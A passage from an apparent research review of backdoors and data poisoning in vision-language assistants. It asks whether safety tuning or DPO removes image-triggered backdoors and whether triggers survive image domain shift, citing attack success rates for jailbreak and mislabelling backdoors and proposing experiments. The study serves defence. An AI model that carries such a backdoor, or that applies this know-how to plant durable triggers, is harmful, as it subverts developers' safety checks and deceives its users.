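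DPO may have had so little effect because of the attack's content. When Xia and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the poisoned dialogues for the immediate attack, it rejected only 0.6% of them. If such a classifier doesn't flag a recommendation for an antidepressant, general safety preferences probably contain few examples that oppose it. But this doesn't explain why PPO worked better with preferences from the same collection. PPO may have benefited from training on the model's own answers, but one run of each method isn't enough to tell.

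Xia and colleagues tested these methods on only one model (Llama3-8B-Instruct), one counselling dataset and one number of poisoned dialogues, and they warn against treating the result as a general comparison of DPO and PPO. They also scored the repairs only by ASR. If PPO made the model reluctant to name *any* drug, part of its apparent success would come from that general change in behaviour. A separate filter on the model's outputs reduced the immediate attack's ASR to 56.72%, nearly as far as PPO did, without changing the weights.

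Souly and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggesting that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish persists through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But Souly and colleagues still call the earlier findings on safety training inconclusive, and they didn't test safety training on their own pretrained backdoors.

### Safety examples mixed into the poisoned data

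Some experiments put safety examples in the same training run as the poisoned examples, which is a different test from safety tuning afterwards. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received a harmful answer. The mixture had as many refusals as poisoned examples.

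The refusals didn't prevent the backdoor. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

This is expected, because the refusals are the clean examples that make the behaviour depend on the trigger. Safety examples in the mixture can therefore make a backdoor more precise by lowering its false activation rate.

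Data for later safety tuning contains refusals but no triggered examples with harmful answers. The model is therefore no longer trained to make an exception when the trigger appears, and refusal may generalise to triggered requests. That seems to have happened in the text models that Cao and colleagues analysed, where later safety training overwrote the backdoor. If safety data fails to prevent a backdoor when mixed with the poisoned examples, a developer can't infer that later safety tuning will fail too.

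### From text triggers to image triggers

A fixed string becomes the same tokens every time, so a text model can learn a response to one exact input. An image trigger reaches the language backbone as vectors that change with the photograph around it and, for a physical object, with the lighting and angle. The backbone therefore has to respond to a range of inputs, some of which may resemble ordinary images, so training on clean data has more chances to weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

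The text-only experiments also used far more poisoned data than the image experiments. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, each model was trained on between 50,000 and 235,000 examples containing the trigger, which made up half of its training data. Tao and colleagues used 92 poisoned images, and the BadSem experiments used 250 poisoned examples. The replication found that backdoors were generally harder to remove when they had been trained in for longer, so a lightly poisoned assistant might lose its backdoor more easily than those text models did.

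On the other hand, a multimodal assistant has a vision encoder, which the text experiments couldn't test. If the encoder is frozen, its part of a backdoor would survive safety tuning, just as it survives clean fine-tuning. Safety tuning without images doesn't use the encoder at all.

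## Whether safety tuning and preference training remove image triggers

Developers can safety-tune an assistant on images as well as text, which at least includes the visual parts of the model in the training. Whether this removes an image-triggered backdoor is largely an open question. Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that further trained an assistant with such a backdoor on multimodal safety or preference data and then measured the backdoor again, though one may exist. For now, any answer has to be inferred from how the training works and from experiments on related questions.

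### How developers safety-tune an assistant

VLGuard is a dataset of images and requests with safe answers, made for supervised safety tuning. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) describes two ways to use it. A developer can mix it into the ordinary instruction data and train once, or train on it separately after the ordinary training.

If the ordinary data contain poisoned examples, it matters whether refusals are mixed in with them or added afterwards. Mixing them in helps the model learn that the trigger is an exception, as it did in Souly and colleagues' text models. Somebody who downloads a finished assistant can only add safety training afterwards.

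Each example used for preference training contains an image, a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *SPA-VL* (2024) provides a safety dataset of this kind, and RLHF-V is another multimodal dataset. Developers can use such data for either PPO or DPO, as with text.

Some developers use text-only preferences even for an assistant that takes images, which gives the encoder and projector nothing to learn from.

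These methods differ widely in how much they change a model. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) compares several of them on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The table gives results on MM-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests with images. A higher defence score means a safer model, and a low response score means the model refuses too many requests. The "ordinary data" are 5,000 general instructions from LLaVA's training set.

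| Later training | Defence score | Response score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| DPO on SPA-VL and ordinary data | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Supervised training on SPA-VL | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Supervised training on VLGuard | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Supervised training on VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.97 | 0.43 |

Safety training that makes a model refuse too little or too much would spoil a test of backdoor removal. The DPO run barely taught the model to resist ordinary harmful requests, although it raised the defence score on a second benchmark from 0.14 to 0.28, so there is little reason to expect such a run to stop triggered requests. The model trained on VLGuard alone refuses so much that a jailbreak backdoor would probably have an attack success rate near zero, whether or not training had removed the backdoor.

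### What DPO changes when no image contains the trigger

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, write the DPO loss for a model that takes images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the request, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model, usually a copy of the model frozen before DPO, gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the scaled margin to a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss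 levels off as the margin grows.

A training step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)\big]$$

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the factor in front is $\beta/2$ for every pair, no matter how well the model already behaves.

In one example pair, the image shows a locked front door without a trigger, and the user asks how to break in. The preferred answer is a refusal, and the rejected one gives instructions. If these are the only two possible answers, the toy model from earlier applies. An ordinary image gives compliance a score of −4, and the trigger adds 8. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and compares the start of DPO with a point where the ordinary part of the score has fallen by 5, so $m = 5$.

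| | Before DPO | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary part of the score | −4 | −9 |
| Chance of compliance without the trigger | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| Amount the trigger adds | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of compliance with the trigger | 98.2% | 27% |
| DPO loss on this pair | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Factor in front of the gradient | 0.050 | 0.038 |

As before, the backdoor works less often even though the trigger's own weight hasn't moved. DPO would continue, since the factor is still three quarters of its starting value. Supervised training on the same refusal would almost have stopped, because its gradient on the score is the chance of compliance, which falls from 0.018 to about 0.0001. Supervised safety tuning therefore has little effect on a backdoored assistant that already refuses ordinary harmful requests, while DPO keeps changing it. That doesn't make DPO the stronger method in practice, since the learning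 rate and length of training also matter, and on LLaVA DPO changed less than supervised tuning did.

The drop to 27% depends on the trigger adding to the ordinary score. If the trigger instead overrides that score, so that a triggered request always scores +4, DPO could push ordinary compliance down to 0.01% and leave triggered compliance at 98.2%. Which description fits a real model better is probably the most important unknown here.

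In text-only experiments, clean DPO had mixed results against backdoors. It deactivated one that unlocked harmful answers in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) one backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.3%. It also had almost no effect on the counselling model that recommended a drug. The successful case used harmlessness preferences, which train the model directly against giving harmful answers. By the same reasoning, SPA-VL would do little against a backdoor that makes a model call a dog a cat. Jian and Yang note that developers also use DPO to reduce hallucinations, meaning false statements about a picture, and preferences of that kind would work better against the dog-and-cat backdoor.

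### What this training can do to answers about images

DPO can change what an assistant reports seeing. In one of several tests of corrupted preference data, Jian and Yang swapped the preferred and rejected answers for pictures of red traffic lights, so that "green" became the preferred colour. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL called the light green in 98.5% of new pictures of red lights, compared with 1.0% after clean DPO. Their own attack reached 98.0% while keeping every preference correct and altering only the images, too slightly for people to notice. The effect was weaker for car colours, where swapped answers reached 64.0% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

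These corrupted models make the mistake on all pictures of red lights, so they have no trigger in the sense used here, and Jian and Yang didn't start from a model that already had a backdoor. But their result helps explain why DPO might fail to remove one. A small share of pairs was enough to reverse an answer when the pairs showed the relevant kind of picture. If 2% of a developer's preference data showed triggered images with the correct answer preferred, DPO might well undo a backdoor just as easily. The developer doesn't have those images, which looks like a bigger obstacle than any weakness in DPO itself. The experiment also suggests that preference data from outside contributors can add a fault to a model that had none.

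Supervised safety tuning has some effect on images unlike those in its training data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), which introduced VLGuard, reports attacks on LLaVA-1.5 using images optimized to make the model produce toxic text. The VLGuard-tuned models became more toxic under attack but stayed safer than the original, even though the attacker could use the tuned weights to optimize the images. A backdoor trigger differs from these images because the model has been trained to give a harmful answer to it.

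### Refusals learned beside the trigger

The image-trigger experiments closest to safety tuning mix refusals into the poisoned training data. *BackdoorVLM* trains its jailbreak backdoors on harmful requests that carry the trigger, paired with harmful answers. According to its supplement, the training data also includes harmful requests *without* the trigger, each paired with an answer that points out the ethical problem and refuses. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

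| Trigger | Compliance with the trigger | Compliance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 35.6% |
| One word in the request | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| One particular photograph | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Cartoon overlay | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Noise patch | 32.3% | 26.1% |

The photograph trigger comes from Tao and colleagues, but *BackdoorVLM* ties it directly to the harmful answer, without the step in which the model recites a jailbreak prompt. When the photograph is absent, the backdoored model complies with 0.0% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 35.6% for the original model. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that whoever supplied the weights had made the model safer. The 0.0% is partly a result of the scoring, because the benchmark counts the same stock opening words that the model was trained to use.

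In the patch row, the model couldn't pick out the trigger. Its training data included similar harmful requests, some answered and some refused, with no difference it could detect, and it ended up complying about a quarter of the time even without the patch. At a 5% poisoning rate, the model did learn to recognise the patch, and it complied 99.7% of the time with the patch and 0.3% without it. So in these runs, the model reliably refused harmful requests without the patch only when the backdoor also worked reliably.

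*ProjLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor trained into LLaVA's projector alone, with an oil-painting style as the trigger. The model complied with 82.0% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. When it was absent, the model gave harmless answers to 99.2% of them, up from 25.0%.

None of these models went through safety training afterwards, so their figures, like those from Souly and colleagues' mixed data, can't show that a backdoor survives it. *BackdoorVLM* lists its lack of support for studying backdoor removal among its limitations.

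Later supervised safety tuning would still have had something to correct in the model that *ProjLens* tested, even though the model refused almost every untriggered harmful request. A model that already refuses every ordinary harmful request should produce small gradients in such tuning, as in the toy example, but this one refused by a narrow margin. The margin matters because supervised training works on the probabilities of the answers and not on the final choice of words. On untriggered harmful requests, *ProjLens* measured a normalised probability of 76.3% for the refusal and 72.4% for the harmful answer, up from 17.4% for the harmful answer in the original model.

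### Why text-only findings might carry over

A multimodal assistant generates its answers with a language network like those in the text-only experiments, and in both cases the safety data lack the trigger. If a backdoor is stored mainly in that network, as Tao and colleagues' backdoor seemed to be, safety tuning trains the weights that hold it, as it does in a text model.

*BackdoorVLM* tested how much each part can contribute by training different parts of LLaVA-1.5 on the same poisoned data. The trigger was the noise patch, and the poisoning rate was 5%. In the last column, the attacker wants the model to answer as though every triggered picture were the Mona Lisa.

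| Parts trained | Fixed refusal | Jailbreak | Car becomes banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language backbone only | 99.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Backbone and projector | 99.3% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three | 99.9% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

When only the backbone was trained, the jailbreak succeeded 97.1% of the time. The encoder's output for the patch did not change, and the backbone learned to respond to that output, much as a text model learns to respond to a string. Findings from text-only models should therefore be a decent guide to this backdoor.

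They are a poor guide to the backdoor in the top row, which has the same success rate but no altered weights in the backbone. If the developer froze the encoder, safety tuning could stop that backdoor only by changing how the backbone responds.

Whether findings about text triggers apply to image triggers depends on which parts of the model the attacker trained. Someone who downloads the finished weights usually can't tell which parts those were.

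### Why they might not

There is some evidence from clean fine-tuning that a backdoor's survival depends on which part of the model the attack changed. *VisualTrap* (2025) attacks agents that operate graphical interfaces, making them act at the place on the screen where the trigger appears. When the attack had changed only the language model, fine-tuning on clean data equal to 30% of the pretraining set reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 40%. When the attack had also changed the vision part, even clean data equal to 50% of the pretraining set had little effect. This wasn't safety tuning, but there is no obvious reason why training on refusals would remove a backdoor from the vision part better than training on ordinary examples did.

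A backdoor in the projector may also work differently from one in a text model. *ProjLens* compared the projector's output before and after poisoning and found that the backdoor had moved the vectors of all images, with or without the trigger, in nearly the same direction. The distance each vector moved correlated with its size when it left the encoder, at above 0.95. On this account, the trigger changes the size of some vectors and so how far they move towards the attacker's answer. For a refusal backdoor, the shared direction corresponded to pieces of text such as "I" and "m", which begin "I'm sorry".

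If that is right, safety training on ordinary pictures acts on the same direction as the backdoor and could weaken it, at least when the developer trains the projector. Text-only safety data would not change that direction. *ProjLens* argues that this mechanism differs from the one in text-only models, but its experiments are on LLaVA-1.5, so the comparison relies on other researchers' accounts of text models.

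Models also seem to learn text triggers more readily than image triggers. *BackdoorVLM* trained some backdoors with a text trigger and an image trigger together, then tested each trigger alone. These results are for LLaVA-1.5 at a 1% poisoning rate. The counterexamples in the last row are extra training examples that contain only one of the two triggers and are paired with a normal answer.

| Trigger pair and behaviour | Text alone | Image alone | Both |
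|---|---|---|---|
| Word and noise patch, jailbreak | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| VL-Trojan, jailbreak | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MABA, car becomes banana | 47.7% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| VL-Trojan with counterexamples, jailbreak | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The text accounts for nearly all of the effect in the two jailbreak rows without counterexamples. The image contributes more when the task is visual, such as swapping cars for bananas, but it still has little effect alone.

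The same patch hardly worked at this poisoning rate when it was the only trigger, which makes the result for the word and patch less striking. VL-Trojan, which uses an optimized patch, is the better test. Its patch appeared useless without counterexamples, but when they were included, the backdoor almost never activated on the text alone and succeeded 99.3% of the time when both triggers were present, so the model was able to recognise the patch. Most likely, the model learned nothing about the patch without counterexamples because the word was enough to predict the attacker's answer.

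For a backdoor with both kinds of trigger, this makes the text-only findings more relevant, because the model responds to the text. For a backdoor with only an image trigger, it is a reason for caution, because a link that is harder for a model to learn may also be weaker and easier to remove. But *BackdoorVLM* measured only how models learn these links, so it doesn't show whether the harder ones are easier to remove.

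The difference between text and image triggers may also come partly from whether the trigger stays constant. A given photograph produces the same vectors every time, and the one in *BackdoorVLM* matched the word trigger at 99.7%. The patch, whose position changed from image to image, did far worse. An experiment that compared a fixed word with a moving patch could not separate the effect of using an image from the effect of varying the trigger.

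### An experiment that would settle it

*BackdoorVLM* already contains almost the right starting point. Its word trigger and its photograph trigger have the same ASR in LLaVA-1.5, 99.7%, and the same false activation rate, 0.0%, and both models came from the same training recipe. What remains is to train both further and see whether they part. Four kinds of later training would be enough, each with the same number of steps and the same trainable parts for both triggers:

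- ordinary instruction data with no safety content, as a control;
- supervised safety tuning on VLGuard, with ordinary data mixed in;
- DPO on SPA-VL;
- DPO on text-only safety preferences.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions is an essential control. If the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.7% to 60% both after VLGuard and after ordinary instructions, the drop could not be attributed to the refusals. Training on text-only preferences would show whether safety training needs to include images.

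Two backdoors with an ASR of 99.7% can still differ in strength, because a success rate near 100% doesn't show how narrowly the model chose each harmful answer. Researchers should also match the two models on the probability of the harmful answer, which *ProjLens* measured, or at least report it. They would need a third backdoor whose image trigger varies, such as the cartoon overlay (95.4% ASR), to separate the effect of using images from the effect of varying the trigger. A version with the poison only in the encoder would test a case that has no counterpart in text.

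For each model, the results should include compliance with and without the trigger and the share of harmless questions that the model refuses. Without the refusal rate, a model like the one trained on VLGuard alone would appear to be repaired. With 500 harmful requests per condition, a 10-point difference in ASR between the two triggers would be about three standard errors, even if both rates were near 50%, the worst case. This covers only the error from testing, so each model would also need to be trained several times with different random seeds.

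If each kind of training reduced ASR about equally for the photograph and the word, text-only findings would be a reasonable guide to image triggers in the language backbone. If the photograph trigger survived only when the encoder was poisoned, survival would depend on which part of the model was poisoned, not on the kind of trigger. A last step would be to fine-tune each apparently repaired model briefly on ordinary, compliant conversations and measure ASR again, because similar training restored the text models' backdoor after pirate tuning.

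## Whether triggers work on images from new domains

A backdoor can fail on images from a new domain even if the model is never trained further. An attacker who implants a backdoor with holiday photographs usually doesn't know whether later users will show the model cartoons, screenshots or X-rays.

One view is that a trigger works only on the kind of image the model learned it from. The vectors that the language backbone receives for a trigger patch depend partly on the surrounding image, and the attacker's training data show the patch only in certain kinds of image. The opposing view is that a distinctive trigger works on any image. The scenes in the poisoned images vary while the trigger stays the same, so only the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's answer, and the model does not need to learn anything more complicated.

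The attacker's training data don't determine which of these happens. If every poisoned image is an oil painting with a white square in the corner, the model could learn to respond to any white square or only to one on an oil painting. Both rules fit the data equally well, because the data contain no photographs with a white square.

### Restyled training images and ordinary test photographs

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested these views most directly in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. They compared ten older attacks on OpenFlamingo, six they class as visual and four as textual. They trained only the layers that combine visual and textual information, and the attacks aimed to make the model produce a caption about a banana.

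The researchers created a domain shift by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw the training images in one of two styles, which they call Expressionism and Realism. They poisoned 5% of the restyled examples, trained the model on the restyled set, and tested it on ordinary photographs from two public collections, COCO and Flickr30K. This setup represents an attacker who must build a dataset without knowing what the user's images look like. It doesn't cover the opposite case, in which the attacker trains on photographs and the user has unusual images.

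Milder domain shifts did little to weaken the triggers. A trigger overlay blended across the whole image worked on 97.62% of COCO photographs and 99.50% of Flickr30K photographs when they were not restyled.

### The domain generalization score

To summarise how well each backdoor carries over, Liang and colleagues introduced the score ASR-G:

$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left[1 + \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{D_k} - \mathrm{ASR}_{D_t}}{\max(\mathrm{ASR}_{D_k}, \mathrm{ASR}_{D_t})},\; 1\right]$$

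The paper defines $D_k$ as the attacker's dataset and $D_t$ as the user's. Taken literally, these definitions produce the wrong score. A backdoor that worked on 99% of the attacker's images but only 8% of the user's would get $1 + 91/99 = 1.92$, which the cap reduces to a perfect score of 1 even though the backdoor failed to carry over.

The published values fit a different reading, in which both attack success rates come from the same ordinary photographs. $\mathrm{ASR}_{D_k}$ is then the rate after training on restyled images, and $\mathrm{ASR}_{D_t}$ the rate after training on the original ones. Liang and colleagues do use $\mathrm{ASR}_{D_t}$ in this second sense when they describe their tests without restyling. The formula then simplifies to

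$$\text{ASR-G} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{shifted training}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{matched training}}},\; 1\right)$$

For example, the plain BadNets patch succeeded on 7.68% of COCO photographs after Expressionism training and got a score of 0.08. If its success rate after matched training was close to 100%, the ratio is about $7.68/100 = 0.077$, which rounds to 0.08. The patch's other scores also imply a matched rate of nearly 100%.

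Like retention, ASR-G doesn't show the starting attack success rate. Because it is capped, it also doesn't show when shifted training made a backdoor work better. The table therefore gives the attack success rates themselves. The last column gives the approximate rate under matched training, calculated from the published scores.

| Trigger | ASR on COCO after Expressionism training | ASR on COCO after Realism training | Implied ASR after matched training |
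|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay on the whole image (Blended) | 99.20% | 98.42% | nearly 100% |
| Pattern optimized against the model (DualKey) | 97.36% | 39.94% | 77% |
| Faint change in the image's smooth variations (LowFrequency) | 51.48% | 1.00% | 70% |
| Pattern made separately for each image (InputAware) | 32.70% | 7.50% | 54% |
| Small fixed patch (BadNets) | 7.68% | 14.32% | nearly 100% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.84% | 0.86% | at least 57% |

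Whether a backdoor survives a change of image domain can depend on its trigger. The overlay and the patch both worked almost perfectly when the training and test images matched. When the training images were restyled, the overlay lost almost none of its success, while the patch lost at least 85%. A test within one domain would have missed this difference.

DualKey's ASR was about 20 points higher after Expressionism training than after matched training, but the cap limits its score to 1.00, the same score it would have if the two ASRs were equal.

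General damage to the models doesn't explain the failures. On COCO, the backdoored models' CIDEr scores, which measure how closely captions match human-written ones, were between 82 and 84 after training on restyled images, compared with about 87 after ordinary tuning. The models could still apply what they had learned about captioning to photographs, but in most cases not what they had learned about the trigger.

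The Flickr30K results support the same conclusions, except that InputAware's ASR after Expressionism training was only 7.90%. The COCO rates are all multiples of 0.02%, which suggests that the test set had 5,000 photographs. With that many, sampling error is at most one or two percentage points. Liang and colleagues don't report how much the rates vary between training runs.

They attribute the generally worse results after Realism training to that style's greater distance from the original images, but their measurements don't clearly support this. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matches its text, then compared the spread of scores in each restyled set with the spread in the original set, on a scale from 0 (identical spreads) to 1. The two restyled sets came out almost the same, at 0.604 and 0.597, yet LowFrequency's ASR was 51.48% with one style and 1.00% with the other. The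 match between picture and text is also an indirect measure of style, since a painted sheep can fit the caption "a sheep" as well as a photographed one does. The patch results don't fit the explanation either, because the patch worked slightly better after Realism training.

### How much ordinary data the patch needs

To find out why the patch failed, Liang and colleagues then trained on mixtures in which 20%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 98% or 100% of the examples were restyled and the rest were original. The patch kept a high attack success rate until about 90% of the data was restyled, and up to that point it did about as well as the overlay. This threshold varied by style. The patch did worse with 90% Realism data than with 98% Expressionism data.

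They conclude that the problem comes from training only on images of one style, not from the patch itself. The model doesn't learn to separate the patch from the style, and adding a small share of ordinary images to the training data is enough to fix this.

The mixing experiment also allows a simpler explanation. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, a mixture with 10% original images would include some ordinary photographs that carried the patch. They would make up

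$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$$

of all training examples. The model may have learned the backdoor directly from these, without transferring anything from one style to another. Such a small share can be enough. In a separate experiment on 350,000 examples from varied sources, the researchers report an ASR of up to 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 700 poisoned examples.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train a model on restyled images with the patch and ordinary photographs without it. If the patch then worked on photographs, the model would have learned to respond to it independently of the style. If the patch still failed, the mixtures probably succeeded because they included patched photographs.

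On either explanation, the patch failed only when the attacker had few or no ordinary photographs, which are the easiest images to get. The 7.68% figure is good evidence that a trigger can be tied to a style, but weak evidence that users with ordinary photographs are safe from patch triggers. It doesn't directly show whether users with rare or private images, such as hospitals, are safe.

### Is it the trigger's distinctiveness?

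One explanation Liang and colleagues suggest is that a trigger carries over to new domains when its pattern is distinctive and doesn't depend on a particular model or kind of data.

Their text experiments partly support this. They trained on questions that a language model had shortened or expanded, then tested on ordinary questions. Triggers made of special characters still worked well, while a writing-style trigger was the most sensitive to the change. Special characters were also easier to learn. With no shift and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a six-character trigger with special symbols had an attack success rate above 99%, compared with 4.78% for an ordinary six-character trigger.

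The results for the overlay, warp and frequency image triggers are consistent with this. The overlay is a fixed, recognisable pattern, while the warp and the frequency change are subtle and vary with the image.

The patch's failure is a problem for this explanation, because the patch is as fixed as the overlay and doesn't depend on the model or the data. The explanation holds only if a patch isn't distinctive enough. The researchers say something like this, but they infer it from the patch's failure and have no separate measure of distinctiveness that could have predicted that failure.

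DualKey may be a counterexample in the other direction, since attackers optimize its trigger against one particular model, yet it ranked second to the overlay in both styles. But its image trigger may not explain all of that result. Liang and colleagues list DualKey with the visual attacks in their main results but describe it as multimodal in a later comparison. If the test questions also contained a text trigger, that text could be much of the reason the backdoor still worked after the shift, as text dominated several combined triggers in *BackdoorVLM*.

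The overlay also differs from the patch by covering the whole picture. Coverage alone can't be enough, because the warp and the frequency change cover the whole picture too, but it may help a trigger that is already recognisable. Enlarging the patch step by step while keeping its pattern the same would be a simple way to test this.

### Or competition with the rest of the picture?

The other explanation is that the picture's ordinary content also influences the answer and can weaken the trigger's effect. An overlay has an advantage because it partly hides that content as well as adding a pattern, while a patch leaves nearly all of it visible.

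This explains the difference between the patch and the overlay without an extra assumption about distinctiveness. It also agrees with Liang and colleagues' heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model. On ordinary photographs, the patch influenced the model, but the rest of the picture influenced it more. So the model seems to have detected the trigger and still described the scene.

The researchers' main evidence for competition comes from a different kind of shift, in which they rewrote the *answers* in the training data to be shorter or longer. ASR generally rose. To explain this, they again used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their texts. For three attacks whose ASR had risen, the match had weakened more for clean examples than for poisoned ones, while the reverse was true for the writing-style trigger, which failed. They take this to mean that a weaker link between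 clean images and their texts leaves more room for the trigger.

The direction is right in all four cases, but the researchers chose those attacks because their results were extreme, and one of them uses a text trigger. The analysis also doesn't cover the image shifts, where the patch failed.

If a trigger competes with an image's ordinary content for influence over the output, it should work better on images the model understands poorly. OpenFlamingo could already describe ordinary photographs before the attack, so the ordinary content of the test images had a strong influence. That influence should be weaker on X-rays, for example, so a trigger learned on photographs might carry over to X-rays better than a trigger learned on paintings carried over to photographs. If a trigger is instead tied to its training domain, it should fail in both cases. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

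### A trigger designed to carry over

Liang and colleagues used both explanations to design an attack called MABA, which changes the patch's appearance and position. A second version, MABA*, adds text triggers and builds on DualKey. They tested both versions on the open assistants OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. Each cell gives the ASR-G for the two styles.

| Attack | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 | Published average |
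|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.01 | 0.318 |
| MABA | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.682 |
| DualKey | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.638 |
| MABA* | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.834 |
| Blended | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.986 |

The published table labels the first number in each cell Realism and the second Expressionism, but these labels are probably swapped. They don't match the main results, where DualKey scored 0.54 after Realism training and 1.00 after Expressionism training. The mismatch appears in both the December 2024 version and the final conference version, but it doesn't affect the averages.

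The published averages also leave out the sixth result in each row, which is BLIP-2 in the second style, and match the mean of the first five. Over all six, BadNets averages 0.267 and MABA 0.612. The published averages therefore overstate how well both attacks carry over, though MABA's gain over BadNets hardly changes, from 0.364 to 0.345.

Liang and colleagues report the gain as 36.4%, meaning 36.4 percentage points. In the December 2024 version, they described the same change as a 114.5% improvement, which is the relative increase from 0.318 to 0.682.

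MABA's advantage comes entirely from OpenFlamingo and Otter. Otter is built on OpenFlamingo and their results are nearly identical, so they aren't independent tests. On BLIP-2, MABA averages 0.235, about half the plain patch's 0.475. The patch's results there are hard to interpret because it carried over almost perfectly from one style and not at all from the other. Repeated training runs would show whether that difference is real.

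The researchers suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because training can change fewer of its parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since the overlay scored 0.98 on BLIP-2 in both styles.

MABA also can't show which explanation for triggers working on new image domains is right. It changes the trigger's appearance and position together, so either change could explain its success on two models.

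### From one photograph collection to another

In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a milder shift, from one collection of photographs to another. They fine-tuned assistants on one collection, implanted a backdoor using 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned examples from a different one, then tested the result on the original collection. The backdoor inserts a fixed phrase into an otherwise normal answer. In BLIP-2, their main model, they trained only the adapter between the frozen vision encoder and the frozen language model.

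Their own attack, VLOOD, adds training terms that keep the model's behaviour on clean images close to the original. The table compares it with simpler attacks on BLIP-2. The caption columns show backdoors implanted with Flickr8k and tested on COCO. The question columns show backdoors implanted with OK-VQA and tested on VQAv2, which are both sets of questions about images.

| Attack | Captions: ASR | Captions: false activation | Questions: ASR | Questions: false activation |
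|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square in a corner | 99.2% | 32.8% | 99.9% | 14.7% |
| Patch in random places | 91.5% | 69.4% | 99.1% | 46.5% |
| Overlay | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 21.7% |
| VLOOD | 99.8% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.7% |

Every trigger carried over if measured by attack success rate alone, whereas in the restyling experiments the trigger stopped working on the new images. However, the simpler backdoors often activated falsely, inserting the phrase into answers about new images that had no trigger. For captions, the randomly placed patch raised the chance of the phrase by only 22 points.

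The direction of the shift mattered for captions. When Lyu and colleagues implanted these backdoors with COCO and tested them on Flickr8k or Flickr30K, false activation was at most 0.1%. Flickr8k is much smaller and less varied than COCO, so a model trained on it may have seen too few kinds of scene to learn when to leave out the phrase.

Clean answers may have been abnormal even when none contained the complete inserted phrase. On Flickr8k, the white-square model's caption quality (CIDEr) fell from 113.5 to 50.0 on clean images. It was 109.6 on triggered images, but the researchers had removed the phrase from those captions before scoring them and removed nothing from the clean ones. If the clean captions contained fragments of the phrase, their scores would drop, but a test for the complete phrase would miss the fragments. Reading some of the clean captions would show whether this happened.

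Lyu and colleagues also don't report how often the same attacks activate falsely when implanted and tested on the same collection, so some of the false activations may come from training on half-poisoned data rather than from the domain shift.

The 99.2% for Lyu and colleagues' patch is hard to compare with the 7.68% that Liang and colleagues measured. Lyu and colleagues poisoned ten times as large a share of the data, attacked a different model and used a different target behaviour. They also tested a smaller change of domain, from Flickr8k to COCO rather than from paintings to photographs, which could alone explain the difference. A fair comparison would apply both shifts to one model at the same poisoning rate.

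Some physical triggers have kept working across a similar change in images. For example, Ni and colleagues trained a balloon backdoor on edited road scenes, and it worked on real photographs. But a trigger can fail on a new domain for reasons unrelated to the scene, because new images may be processed differently. Blur alone nearly disabled *FreqDoor*'s trigger in LLaVA.

### What tests within one domain can show

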